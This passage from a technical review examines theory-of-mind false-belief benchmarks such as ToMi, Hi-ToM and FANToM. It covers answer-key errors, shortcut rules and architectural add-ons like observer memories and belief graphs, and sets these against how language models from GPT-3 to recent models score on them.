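|---|---|---|
| First-order, true belief | 94.29% | 92% |
| First-order, false belief | 54.95% | 68% |
| Second-order, true belief | 85.08% | 79% |
| Second-order, false belief | 36.55% | 89% |

Accuracy on second-order false beliefs rose by 52 points. The corrected answers probably explain much of this rise. In the old test set, nearly half of the second-order false-belief questions had the real location as their official answer. If the training set had the same fault, the network was trained to ignore many of the beliefs that the test then asked about.

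The comparison isn't controlled, though. The stories are new, a different team trained the network, and the set of questions counted as false beliefs has changed. Accuracy on first-order false beliefs also rose by 13 points, but Arodi and Cheung report errors only in the second-order answers, so something other than corrected first-order answers must have produced that gain. The training settings or the removal of contradictory second-order examples may have caused it. To isolate the effect of the labels, one would have to train the same network with the same settings on the same stories, once with the old answers and once with the corrected ones.

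Arodi and Cheung report that the memory network and the relation network still did poorly on false beliefs with the corrected data, but they do not give the scores.

Even for the entity network, the overall accuracy is flattering. The new test set has 1,571 first-order questions about true beliefs and 424 about false ones. Always answering with the real location would score

$$\frac{1571}{1571 + 424} \approx 78.7\%$$

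on first-order questions, while getting every false belief wrong. The entity network scored 87%, only about eight points more. For second-order questions, with 958 true beliefs and 1,036 false ones, the same habit would score just 48%, and the network's 84% is much more impressive by comparison.

The second-order result still isn't good evidence of second-order reasoning. When Sally misses the move and never finds out, Anne expects her to look in the fridge, and Sally expects Anne to look there too. Both second-order questions have the same answer, so a network only has to detect that somebody missed the move. For the first-order questions, it also has to identify who missed it. This could be why the network again did better on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

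You and colleagues generalize the problem with what they call effective order. For a question about what Anne thinks Sally believes, they find the latest event that determines Anne's own belief and the latest event that determines what she thinks Sally believes. The question has an effective order of two if these events differ and one if they are the same. When the effective order is one, giving Anne's own belief produces the right answer. In the false-belief story, "where does Anne think Sally will look?" has an effective order of two, because Anne saw the move and knows that Sally didn't. "Where does Sally think Anne will look?" has an effective order of one, because the last time Sally saw the milk determines both her own belief and what she thinks Anne believes.

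Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions have an effective order of two. For the remaining 63.8%, a model could ignore the second character and still answer correctly. This audit uses the story events rather than ToMi's answers, so correcting the answers doesn't remove the problem.

### Several datasets called ToMi

Later researchers repaired ToMi in different ways. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (*Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, 2022) generated new data with the published code and noticed that some false-belief questions were labeled with what was true instead of what the character believed. They removed these questions, cutting the training set from 5,994 to 5,190 and the development set from 5,994 to 5,170. They wrote that they didn't know why the code had produced them, although Arodi and Cheung had described two causes the year before.

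Sap and colleagues then sampled the remaining questions to make the question types more equal in number. Their final set has 389 first-order questions about true beliefs and 231 about false ones, so a model that always gives the real location would score about 63% on first-order questions, compared with 79% on Arodi and Cheung's version. A score of 75% would be better than that model's on Sap and colleagues' version but worse on Arodi and Cheung's, so ToMi results are comparable only if they come from the same version.

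*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* corrects the second-order answers and also deals with an ambiguity in ToMi's stories, which often don't state which room a container is in. In one story, Oliver and Ethan enter a front yard, Liam enters the kitchen, and an object is in a basket. Ethan then goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. To answer where Ethan thinks the object is, a reader has to infer that the basket was in the front yard, because Oliver was there when he moved the object.

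The researchers gave this story to 20 people with different nouns filled in. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of the answers agreed with ToMi's answer, the basket. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, where Ethan now is, so people may well have assumed that he would find the apple there. The generator doesn't account for such assumptions when it fills in the nouns. The corrected version follows each mention of a container with a sentence stating which room it is in.

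Neither repair adds new kinds of story to ToMi. The same researchers trained a version of the language model GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it averaged 98.5% on ToMi. They then tested it on three sets of stories that arranged the same types of sentence differently. Its accuracy fell to 51% on stories with two false-belief episodes in separate rooms, 68% on stories with three active characters instead of two, and 32% on stories in which one object moves through four containers.

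## Giving each character a separate memory or a place in time

Other researchers kept the tests but changed the networks, adding something that false-belief questions seem to require, such as a record of what each character saw or a way back to the moment when a character left. A higher score after such a change doesn't prove that the network had failed because it lacked that structure, since the addition may do the hard part of the task for the network.

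### One memory per character

Grant and colleagues made the first such change in 2017, with a design now called the multiple-observer model. For a story with $N$ sentences and $M$ characters, they supply a matrix $S$ with $N$ rows and $M+1$ columns. The entry $S_{ij}$ is 1 if observer $j$ witnesses the event in sentence $i$, and 0 otherwise. The extra column is for an observer who witnesses every event.

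The model fills a separate observer memory from each column, leaving out the sentences marked 0. It then reads every memory in the usual way, which gives one output $o_\ell$ per observer. A second attention step compares these outputs with the question vector $u$ and mixes them:

$$r_\ell = \frac{e^{u \cdot o_\ell}}{\sum_n e^{u \cdot o_n}}, \qquad \hat{a} = f\Big(u + \sum_\ell r_\ell\, o_\ell\Big)$$

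Here $f$ is the final step that turns a vector into an answer. If all the weight goes to the all-seeing observer, the model is the ordinary memory network.

Accuracy rose in every training condition. The ordinary network had failed when trained on all three templates together, but the new model was nearly perfect on both the true-belief and false-belief tests after the same training. It put most of its attention on Sally's memory in false-belief stories, but favored no memory in true-belief stories because all the memories held the same sentences.

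The masks make the task much simpler because one rule, "give the last container in Sally's memory", answers every question in all three templates, including those that state Sally's belief outright. In the false-belief test, Sally's memory leaves out the sentence about Anne moving the milk, so the only container left is the pantry. In the true-belief test, her memory includes that sentence, so the last container is the fridge. The ordinary network had no single rule that worked for all three templates, so mixing them hurt its performance.

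Grant and colleagues report that, with observer memories, training on the AB and BA mixture gave much the same accuracies as training on the test's own template. The mixture was meant to test whether a network could chain the two causal links, but the same masking rule lets the model pass without doing so, so this result doesn't show that it can.

Above all, the network was given the matrix. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a reader would normally have to infer who saw what, and that they assumed the labels to study their effect. But working out that Sally missed the move is most of what the false-belief test requires. The network only had to learn which memory to use, which was easier because every question was about the same role, the character who might have left. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would use Anne's memory to answer a question about her.

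### The same model on the 2018 benchmark

Nematzadeh and colleagues tested the multiple-observer model alongside the other three networks. Its best version scored 100% on ToM-easy and 91.11% on ToM, almost nine points above the ordinary memory network. With distractors, it scored 95.81% and 87.43%, the smallest losses of the four. It still failed seven of the 12 cells in ToM. Three of the failures were memory questions, with scores between 90.5% and 93.2%. The belief questions changed in an uneven way:

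| Question | Kind of story | Memory network | Multiple-observer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | True belief | 78.2% | Passed |
| First-order | False belief | 17.3% | 56.4% |
| First-order | Second-order false belief | 56.4% | 90.3% |
| Second-order | True belief | 42.9% | Passed |
| Second-order | False belief | Passed | 92.5% |
| Second-order | Second-order false belief | Passed | 90.3% |

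The 56.4% on the Sally-Anne question is surprising. Sally's memory of that episode contains only the correct container, so a model that relied on her memory should have done well.

Writing out the matrix for the longest story suggests why it didn't. Neither paper prints this matrix or discusses the two problems it reveals. It follows from the rule that a character's memory receives only the sentences for which that character is present, counting a character's own arrival and departure:

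| Sentence | All-seeing | Anne | Sally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anne entered the kitchen. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Sally entered the kitchen. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The milk is in the fridge. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Sally exited the kitchen. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Anne moved the milk to the pantry. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Anne exited the kitchen. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Sally entered the kitchen. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When Sally comes back, she sees the milk in the pantry, because the benchmark treats containers as transparent. No sentence reports this, so the pantry doesn't appear in her memory, which holds sentences 2, 3, 4 and 7. A model that read only Sally's memory would answer "fridge" to the first-order question, but the correct answer is "pantry". To get both false-belief stories right, the model has to use Sally's memory when she stays away and another memory when she returns. The ordinary network had trouble learning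 this same distinction between similar stories.

The scores fit this explanation. A model that always relied on Sally's memory would do well on the first-order question when she stays away and badly when she returns. The actual model scored 56.4% when she stayed away and 90.3% when she returned. Typical runs on ToM-easy had the same pattern, so interference from other episodes can't be the whole cause. Training seems to have made the model rely less on the memory meant to help it. In the 2017 stories, by contrast, a returning character does not see the new location, so Sally's memory always gave the right answer.

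The other problem concerns second-order questions. Working out where Anne thinks Sally will look requires the events that both of them witnessed, which are sentences 2, 3 and 4. The last container in those sentences is the fridge, the correct answer. Anne's memory also includes the move to the pantry, and Sally's includes a return that Anne doesn't know about. Sally's memory happens to give the right answer, but only because it lacks what she saw when she came back. Adding "The milk is in the pantry" after sentence 7 would repair her memory, which would then give the right first-order answer but the wrong second-order one.

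Multiplying Anne's column by Sally's would mark exactly the sentences they share. The model can't do this because it reads each memory separately and then takes a weighted sum of the outputs, which doesn't isolate what the memories have in common.

### Going back to the moment a character left

Arodi and Cheung's model, Textual Time Travel, is a version of the entity network that keeps a single set of memory cells and saves a copy of all of them after every sentence. Later updates can't change the saved copies. To answer a question about a belief, the model chooses a moment in the story, loads the copy saved then and reads the object's location from it.

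Three assumptions about people guide the choice. Characters perceive only what is in their current location, assume that their latest information is still correct, and assume that everyone else works the same way. In the rule-based version, a program uses these assumptions to set an exit time for each character. If a character leaves and doesn't return, the exit time is the moment of leaving. Otherwise, it is the end of the story. A first-order question uses the exit time of the character it asks about, and a second-order question uses the earlier of the two characters' exit times.

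In one of the printed stories, spinach is in a blue crate when Logan leaves the lounge at sentence 6, and Noah moves it to a blue suitcase at sentence 7. The question is where Logan thinks Noah will search. Logan's exit time is 6 and Noah's is 7, so the model goes back to sentence 6 and should find the spinach in the crate.

Taken literally, the rule fails on the seven-sentence story about Sally and Anne. Anne's exit time is 6, and Sally's is 7 because she returns. The earlier time is 6, and by then the milk is already in the pantry. But Anne thinks Sally will look in the fridge, so the right moment is sentence 4, when the two were last together. In their comment on the spinach story, however, Arodi and Cheung describe the choice as the last time both characters were in the main location, which would also work here.

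Their scores suggest that the program follows this better rule. The corrected test set has 424 first-order false-belief questions, at most one per story, and each of those stories should also have two second-order false-belief questions. Those make up 848 of the 1,036 second-order false-belief questions, and the other 188 should come from stories in which somebody returns. A program that got all 188 wrong could score at most 82%, but the rule-based version scored 95%.

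The learned version replaces the program that looks for exits. Arodi and Cheung added questions such as "What is the location of Abigail?" to the training stories, with labels for whether she is in the main location, in another one or somewhere unknown. At test time, the model answers this question after every sentence and uses the answers to find when Abigail was last in the room with the object. The network learns where people are, but the designers still supply the rule that a character's belief dates from the moment the character left.

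| Question | Entity network | Time travel, rule | Time travel, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, true belief | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| First-order, false belief | 68% | 94% | 98% |
| Second-order, true belief | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Second-order, false belief | 89% | 95% | 94% |

All three models answered every memory and reality question correctly. The two new models did much better than the old network on false-belief questions, where it was weakest, with small losses on true-belief questions. Overall accuracy rose only from 90% for the old network to 93% and 92% for the new ones, partly because true-belief questions outnumber false-belief ones.

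Arodi and Cheung had also changed other parts of the entity network, so they tested their version with the time travel removed. It scored 86% on first-order questions and 85% on second-order ones, close to the original's 87% and 84%. The gain therefore came from choosing which moment's memory to read. This is good evidence that the entity network's errors came from reading its memory at the wrong time, because the same kind of memory gives the right answer when the model reads it at the right time.

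The learned version had picked up less about location than its scores suggest. In another spinach story, Arodi and Cheung asked "What is the location of spinach?" after each sentence. The model answered "hallway" after the second sentence, in which Ella entered the hallway, although the spinach did not appear until the fifth. When they asked "Where is the spinach?" instead, the model gave the right container from the fifth sentence onwards. Arodi and Cheung conclude that the model had associated the wording "What is the location of" with people. This doesn't affect its scores on ToMi, where it needs that wording only to locate characters.

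*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* retrained the learned version, which then averaged 92.3% on ToMi. On the paper's rearranged stories, it scored 49% with two rooms, 65% with three active characters and 78% with four containers. Rewording the sentences in ToMi itself lowered its average by 54 points. A correct rule about belief doesn't help much if the components that supply its inputs have learned only one way of describing a character leaving.

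### Belief graphs for language models

Language models can handle varied wording, so several groups combined them with the same two ideas. SymbolicToM, from *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, keeps a graph of people, objects, containers and rooms for what each character believes, and another for what each character thinks each other character believes. One more graph records the true state of the story.

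For each sentence, a language model writes the resulting state, such as "The celery is in the box". Other ready-made models convert this into a link in the graph and find old links that contradict it. The witnesses are the characters connected to the new link in the true graph. The program updates only the graphs whose named characters are all witnesses, so the graph for "what Anne thinks Sally thinks" changes only when both are witnesses.

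This solves both problems with the observer matrix. When a character enters a room, the program copies everything in that room from the true graph into the character's own graph. (The paper describes ToMi's containers as opaque, but this step treats their contents as visible.) In the seven-sentence story, Sally's graph gains the pantry when she returns, but the graph for what Anne thinks Sally thinks still contains the fridge because Anne has left.

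To answer a question, the program selects the matching graph, retrieves the sentences it came from, and changes "Where will Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?" The language model receives only those sentences and the simpler question. This raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 Davinci on ToMi from 54% to 92%, and that of GPT-4 from 76% to about 96%. On each of the three sets of rearranged stories, GPT-4 reached 100%, up from 58%, 62% and 97%.

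Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that SymbolicToM stores the beliefs explicitly instead of having the language model reason about them. Their own method, TimeToM, numbers the sentences as points in time and asks the model to list the events each character is aware of. For a second-order question, a separate tool finds the times that both characters witnessed. This is the product of two columns, which the multiple-observer model did not compute. The tool then turns the question into a first-order one about that period and gives that question to the model as feedback on its first answer. GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi rose from 66.5% to 96.0%. The objection also applies partly to TimeToM, since its tool carries out the step that makes second-order questions difficult.

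The set of shared times is also the same whichever character the question names first, so TimeToM's tool will treat "where does Anne think Sally will look?" and "where does Sally think Anne will look?" alike. A person might well distinguish them in the seven-sentence story, because Sally returns to find the milk in the pantry and could guess that Anne, who had been alone with it, moved it there.

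Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) designed *EnigmaToM* to avoid SymbolicToM's growing number of graphs. With five characters and questions up to the fourth order, there are 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 = 205 possible chains of different characters. EnigmaToM uses only six graphs, one for the whole story and one for each character. It gets the locations of characters and objects either from the language model itself or from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers trained on descriptions of how things change in WikiHow instructions. For a second-order question, it removes the events that the first character missed and then those that the second missed.

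GPT-4o's accuracy on ToMi rose from 76.7% to 84.7% when the language model supplied the locations, and to 79.5% when the trained Llama model did. EnigmaToM both removes events a character missed and adds details about objects to the story, so Xu and colleagues tested the two steps separately. Removing events without adding details gave 81.1%, while adding details without removing events gave 67.4%, which is worse than doing neither. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the events. EnigmaToM's lead over the best competing method on ToMi shrank slightly as the base model grew.

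### Hiding what a character missed, or stating it

All these methods hide events, and they can mistakenly hide one that the character saw. In one published example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to list only the events that Liam knew about. It kept Liam's arrival and departure but left out the placing of a radish in a crate, which he had seen. The model then gave the wrong container.

*PICTURE* argues for leaving the story whole and stating what the character does not know. Its first prompt asks the model which events the character does and does not know about, then tells it to think step by step. A second prompt extracts the answer. The researchers prefer this approach because methods that hide events usually require a strict output format, which can make a language model reason less well. They say hiding events also removes the need for an ability that psychologists associate with theory of mind in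 children, which is to suppress a response to something irrelevant that is still present. The paper compares hiding events to cheating in the Stroop test, which requires people to name the ink colour of a word for a different colour and would be easy if they could erase the word first.

Before testing the prompt, the researchers checked the idea with a version of ToMi that records who perceived each event. They put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before every event the named character had missed. Accuracy improved substantially on false-belief questions and did not fall on true-belief ones. Like the 2017 matrix, this test gave the model a record of who saw what, but in words and without separate memories.

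With the full method, the language model has to infer that. GPT-4o's accuracy on ToMi rose from 74.6% to 91.8%, compared with 79.4% for SimToM, an earlier prompt that hides events. In a sample of 50 false-belief questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo with SimToM kept an event that the character had missed in 18% of cases and removed one that the character had witnessed in 30%. With PICTURE, these error rates were 2% and 6%.

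| Method | Language model | ToMi, unaided | ToMi, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymbolicToM | GPT-3 Davinci | 54% | 92% |
| SymbolicToM | GPT-4 | 76% | 96% |
| TimeToM | GPT-4 | 66.5% | 96.0% |
| EnigmaToM | GPT-4o | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| PICTURE | GPT-4o | 74.6% | 91.8% |

The scores in this table aren't directly comparable because the studies used different samples of ToMi, and not all of them used a corrected version. The scores also depend on implementation. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt TimeToM from its published prompts, GPT-4o scored 72.3% with it, lower than it scored without any method.

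The case against hiding is weaker than the headline scores make it look. In the most direct comparison, which added a hiding step to PICTURE itself, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions fell only from about 83.5% to 81.9%, although on a set of conversations it fell from 58.1% to 34.6%. Suppressing unknown events also doesn't explain GPT-4o's scores on ToMi very well. Its accuracy rose more on true-belief questions (from 64.2% to 91.1%) than on false-belief ones (from 80.2% to 90.5%), even though there should be little to suppress when a character has seen everything that matters. For GPT-4o, the prompt may help mainly by making the model check who was present.

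PICTURE also fails on a story in which Lucas leaves a crawlspace, Logan moves some broccoli from a drawer to a bucket and leaves, and Lucas comes back. The question is where Logan thinks Lucas will search for the broccoli. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly listed what Logan knew, noted that Logan had last known the broccoli to be in the bucket, and answered "bucket". The right answer is the drawer, because Logan saw Lucas leave before the move. The prompt covers only one character's knowledge, so it doesn't direct the model to the events that both characters witnessed.

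### Was the structure missing?

These methods differ most in who works out what each character saw:

| Method | Source of who saw what | What is left for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-observer model | Labels from the researchers | Choosing a memory and reading a container from it |
| Time travel, rule | A program that finds exits | Reading a location from an earlier copy |
| Time travel, learned | The network, trained with location labels | Tracking people and reading a location |
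| SymbolicToM | Graphs, with ready-made models | Answering "Where is the celery?" from selected sentences |
| TimeToM | The language model | Listing known events and answering; a tool finds the shared times |
| EnigmaToM | Locations from a language model, then a program | Answering a first-order question from a shortened story |
| PICTURE | The language model | The whole task, with a hint about what to consider |

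Near the top of the table, success mostly confirms that a network can find an object once irrelevant events are removed, which the reality questions had already established. If a model passes once it has the labels, it probably failed without them because it could not produce or use that information. But its success doesn't show that it needed separate memories.

On the Sally-Anne question in ToM, giving the memory network a separate memory for each observer helped much less than cutting its memory to ten sentences (56.4% against 97.5%), even though the cut added no information about who saw what. The network therefore failed more because of interference from other episodes than because it lacked a separate memory for Sally.

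Networks without the added structure have also done as well or better. On ToM, the entity network passed every belief question and the relation network had a higher average than the multiple-observer model, although neither had observer memories. The GPT-3 model trained on ToMi, which had no such structure, averaged six points higher on ToMi than Textual Time Travel. On the rearranged stories, GPT-3 did about as badly as Textual Time Travel on two of the three sets and much worse on the third (32% against 78%). The built-in principle seems to have helped with the kind of change it was designed for, in which an object keeps moving after someone leaves. Transformers can also form comparable internal structure without having it built in.

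A better experiment would test the effect of the information separately from that of the architecture. One version would give the ordinary memory network the same labels as extra words in each sentence ("seen by Anne") and keep its single memory. If it then did as well as the multiple-observer model, the information would explain the difference between them. Another version would keep the extra memories but fill them according to a scrambled matrix, to check whether some of the gain comes from having more memories to read. None of the papers reports either control for a memory network. The nearest equivalent is the test with "Liam does not know that", in which the labels were enough for language models.

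Researchers can also let the network learn what to retrieve. In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues did this in a gridworld. Their model, ToMMY, stored a character's past behaviour. After keys were swapped without the character seeing, ToMMY predicted the character's movements better than a network that compressed the past behaviour into one vector.

Recent language models probably already have the ability to track what a character believes. PICTURE gives GPT-4o no graph, labels or separate memory, only a request to consider what a character knows and some general rules about who sees what. The model must already have been able to work out most of the answers, but it did not reliably do so when asked directly. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.7% on ToMi's false-belief questions even when told to "completely ignore" what the character thinks, compared with 64.6%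 without any such prompt.

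## The same tests given to large language models

The networks of 2017 to 2021 started with random weights and learned everything, even which words name containers, from thousands of stories produced by the same generator as the test. A large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and researchers usually give it a false-belief story without further training, so its score means something different from the earlier networks' scores.

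A trained network that passes may have learned rules that work only for one story generator, like the four rules that solve the 2018 benchmark. This explanation is less likely for a large language model, which usually hasn't been trained on thousands of labelled stories from that generator. But its training text may include the test itself, which is known as data contamination. The Sally-Anne story appears in many textbooks and articles, and several benchmarks are online with their answers.

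Language models can also fail for different reasons than networks trained on a test's own examples. A language model has to guess the test's conventions, such as whether containers are transparent. It also loses marks for correct answers wherever the answer key is wrong, while a trained network can learn to reproduce the key's mistakes. If about 463 of the 5,994 answers in ToMi's original test set are wrong, as the audit described earlier suggests, a model that reasoned perfectly would score only about 92%.

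### From GPT-3 to stories built to cause errors

In 2022, Sap and colleagues reported that GPT-3 answered about 60% of ToMi questions correctly, well below human accuracy. Results soon improved. In 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski published a study that used 40 new false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, to prevent models from answering from memory (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). To pass one task, a model had to get eight versions of a story right, including versions in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

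Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had shown in 2023 that small changes to the tests could make a model fail. In one classic test, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed altered versions like this one.

A model that had memorised the plot would make this mistake, but so would one that failed to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study by Pi and others, who stated implications of this kind in the story and found that many of the errors disappeared. In those cases the models could infer the belief once they were told what the character had seen. The 2018 benchmark's see-through containers pose a similar difficulty, except that Ullman's story does say that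 the bag is transparent, so the error counts more against the model.

Contamination also complicates comparisons with people. GPT-4 matched human performance on false-belief tests that researchers had collected from earlier publications, which its training text probably included. It scored about ten percentage points below people on a set of questions that another group wrote from scratch.

Because Ullman's alterations are now public too, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* uses new stories based on the same principles. It finds that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, handle such changes better than other models. The researchers attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer rather than a new way of reasoning about minds.

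ExploreToM, published in 2025, uses a program to build many possible plots and search for those that a given model gets wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9% on these stories. Because the program selected for failure, this figure doesn't estimate GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary false-belief stories. A model that gets 95% of all possible stories right can still score close to zero on a test drawn mostly from the other 5%.

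Deeply nested beliefs don't seem to explain the stories' difficulty either. You et al. examined 3,298 second-order questions about locations in ExploreToM's published sample, and the two layers of belief depended on different events in only 6.6% of them. GPT-4o's errors on these stories are more likely to come from failures to track who saw which event.

### Which tests are solved

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models do much better on short stories, and current ones can solve the basic Sally-Anne test. In an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's false belief, whatever its level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o gave that container 43% in one version of the story and about 77%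 in others.

Earlier work cited in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that ToMi is close to solved when models reason step by step. Yi, Zhu and colleagues left ToMi out of their own experiments because so few errors remained to study. BigToM, a set of false-belief and true-belief stories in more natural language, is also close to solved. In *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 99% of 400 BigToM questions correctly.

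FANToM and Hi-ToM are harder. FANToM consists of conversations that people leave and rejoin, with questions about what they believe after missing part of the discussion. Hi-ToM has questions up to the fourth order ("where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?"). Its stories also contain lies, and each question has 15 possible answers, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) explains. The scores below are for models that reasoned step by step without other help:

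| Test | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM, 400 first-order questions | GPT-5.4 | 99.0% |
| FANToM, 324 belief questions | GPT-5.4 | 88.0% |
| FANToM, questions about who has which information | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.5% |
| Hi-ToM, 400 selected questions | GPT-5.4 | 77.8% |
| Hi-ToM, full set | GPT-6 Sol | 80.3% |
| Hi-ToM, full set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% |

The two FANToM scores come from different models and different kinds of question, so the table can't show which difference explains the gap. Yi and colleagues report a human score of 87.5% on the questions where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored so low. The model reached 79.3% when a program tracked the events for it.

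The Hi-ToM scores look worse than they are. Each of the 600 questions appears twice, with different instructions, and You and colleagues found that the two copies of 138 questions have contradictory official answers. A model that answers both copies in the same way can be right about only one of them. If the scores cover all 1,200 copies, the highest possible score for such a model is

$$\frac{2 \times 462 + 138}{1200} = 88.5\%$$

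GPT-6 Sol was therefore about eight points short of a perfect result, not twenty.

GPT-5.4 got all 400 of Lei and colleagues' selected questions right using a method that explicitly builds up what each character knows, but GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% when You and colleagues used the same method on the full set. The contradictory answers could account for at most 11.5 points of this difference. Without a special method, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.3% in one study and 70.6% in the other. The selection of questions and the details of the prompt affect scores a great deal, so comparing scores across the two studies doesn't show which model is better.

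With explicit tracking of beliefs, models can solve at least one selection of Hi-ToM questions. But a high score is weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning. According to You and colleagues, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions depend on four different events. For 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question, compared with about 67% of the second-order questions. This may be why GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step, did better on fourth-order questions (71%) than on second-order ones (60%), although the other models in that study did worse at the fourth order.

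To remove these shortcuts, You and colleagues wrote HopToM, a test in which every added character brings in another event. When GPT-6 Sol had to answer immediately, its accuracy fell from 92% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones. Four leading models averaged 20% on fourth-order questions, and 60.5% on the prose versions of the stories when they could reason at length. People answered only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, though unlike the models they couldn't look back at the story.

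You et al. examined the wrong answers of two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On second-order questions, most of these answers gave the second character's own belief instead of what the first character thought it was. Five- and six-year-olds mostly make the same error.

One study seems to contradict the finding that reasoning helps. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The researchers conclude that long deliberation harms accuracy.

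However, the researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) wherever a model's settings allowed it. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 8,200 characters, close to the length where the errors cluster. Some models may have reached the limit before giving an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This fits their explanation, but it would also be expected if unfinished responses were the problem.

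### Forty-one models and 192 balanced passages

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models, which makes contamination hard to rule out. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with publicly available weights, from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. The models were small or mid-sized, dated from 2023 and 2024, and had to complete a sentence.

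In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. He comes back, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. He leaves in both versions, so a model can't find the answer just by detecting that he leaves, as the memory network may have done with "exited". It could still rely on the word "watches".

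There are 12 such scenarios. Each has 16 versions, which vary whether David sees the move, which of the two endings the passage has, which place it mentions first and which it mentions last:

$$12 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 192$$

Each place appears twice in every passage. A model that always picks the first or last place mentioned, the original location or the real location will score exactly 50%.

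Trott and colleagues didn't ask the models to write an answer. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next word:

$$\text{log odds} = \log \frac{p(\text{garage})}{p(\text{fridge})}$$

Positive log odds mean the model favours the garage, where the wine started, and negative log odds mean it favours the fridge. A model counted as sensitive to David's knowledge if its log odds differed reliably between the versions in which he saw the move and those in which he didn't. It counted as accurate if it favoured the right place.

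A model can be sensitive to what a character sees without being accurate. In an invented example, a model's log odds of "garage" over "fridge" are −3 when David sees the move and −1 when he misses it. The probability of "garage" rises when it should, but "fridge" is still more likely both times, so the model's accuracy is 50%.

Of the 41 models, 14 were sensitive to the character's knowledge, all in the right direction. The average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. In an earlier experiment, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7% of their answers were right.

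Scores rose by about eight points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, but size alone didn't close the gap with people. In an additional test of seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters, all were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but the best scored 73.4%. Asking chat versions of the models a direct question raised their average from 59.4% to 62% and didn't improve the best models' scores, so the sentence-completion format wasn't the main obstacle.

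Both people and models were also more likely to choose the original place when the last sentence used "David thinks" rather than "David goes to get". In ordinary speech, saying that somebody thinks something can hint that it isn't true. This wording affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but whether David had seen the move affected people more than it affected any model in the main sample.

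Trott and colleagues infer that patterns in language could explain how people respond to "thinks", but do not fully explain how they respond to what a character has seen. The study supports this for the models it tested, but it included no current leading models, so it doesn't show that those fall short of people on these passages. The passages had been public since 2023, so some of the tested models may have been trained on them, though the low average suggests that this didn't help much.

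### Does the model know where the object is?

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) added control questions to the 192 passages to check whether a model had lost track of the wine. To see which abilities appeared first, they used copies of OLMo 2 and an older family, Pythia, saved at different points in training.

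Performance on the false-belief task depended on both model size and amount of training. Pythia models of every size were still at chance after about 300 billion tokens of training. OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better than chance, but only late in training runs of 4 or 5 trillion tokens. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, gained little from a similar amount of training.

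Averaged over training, Pythia's largest model, with 12 billion parameters, performed at about chance. It was right 34.3% of the time when the character had a false belief and 64.1% when the belief was true. What the character knew made almost no difference, since the model favoured the object's real location about 66% of the time when the character had missed the move and 64% when the character had seen it.

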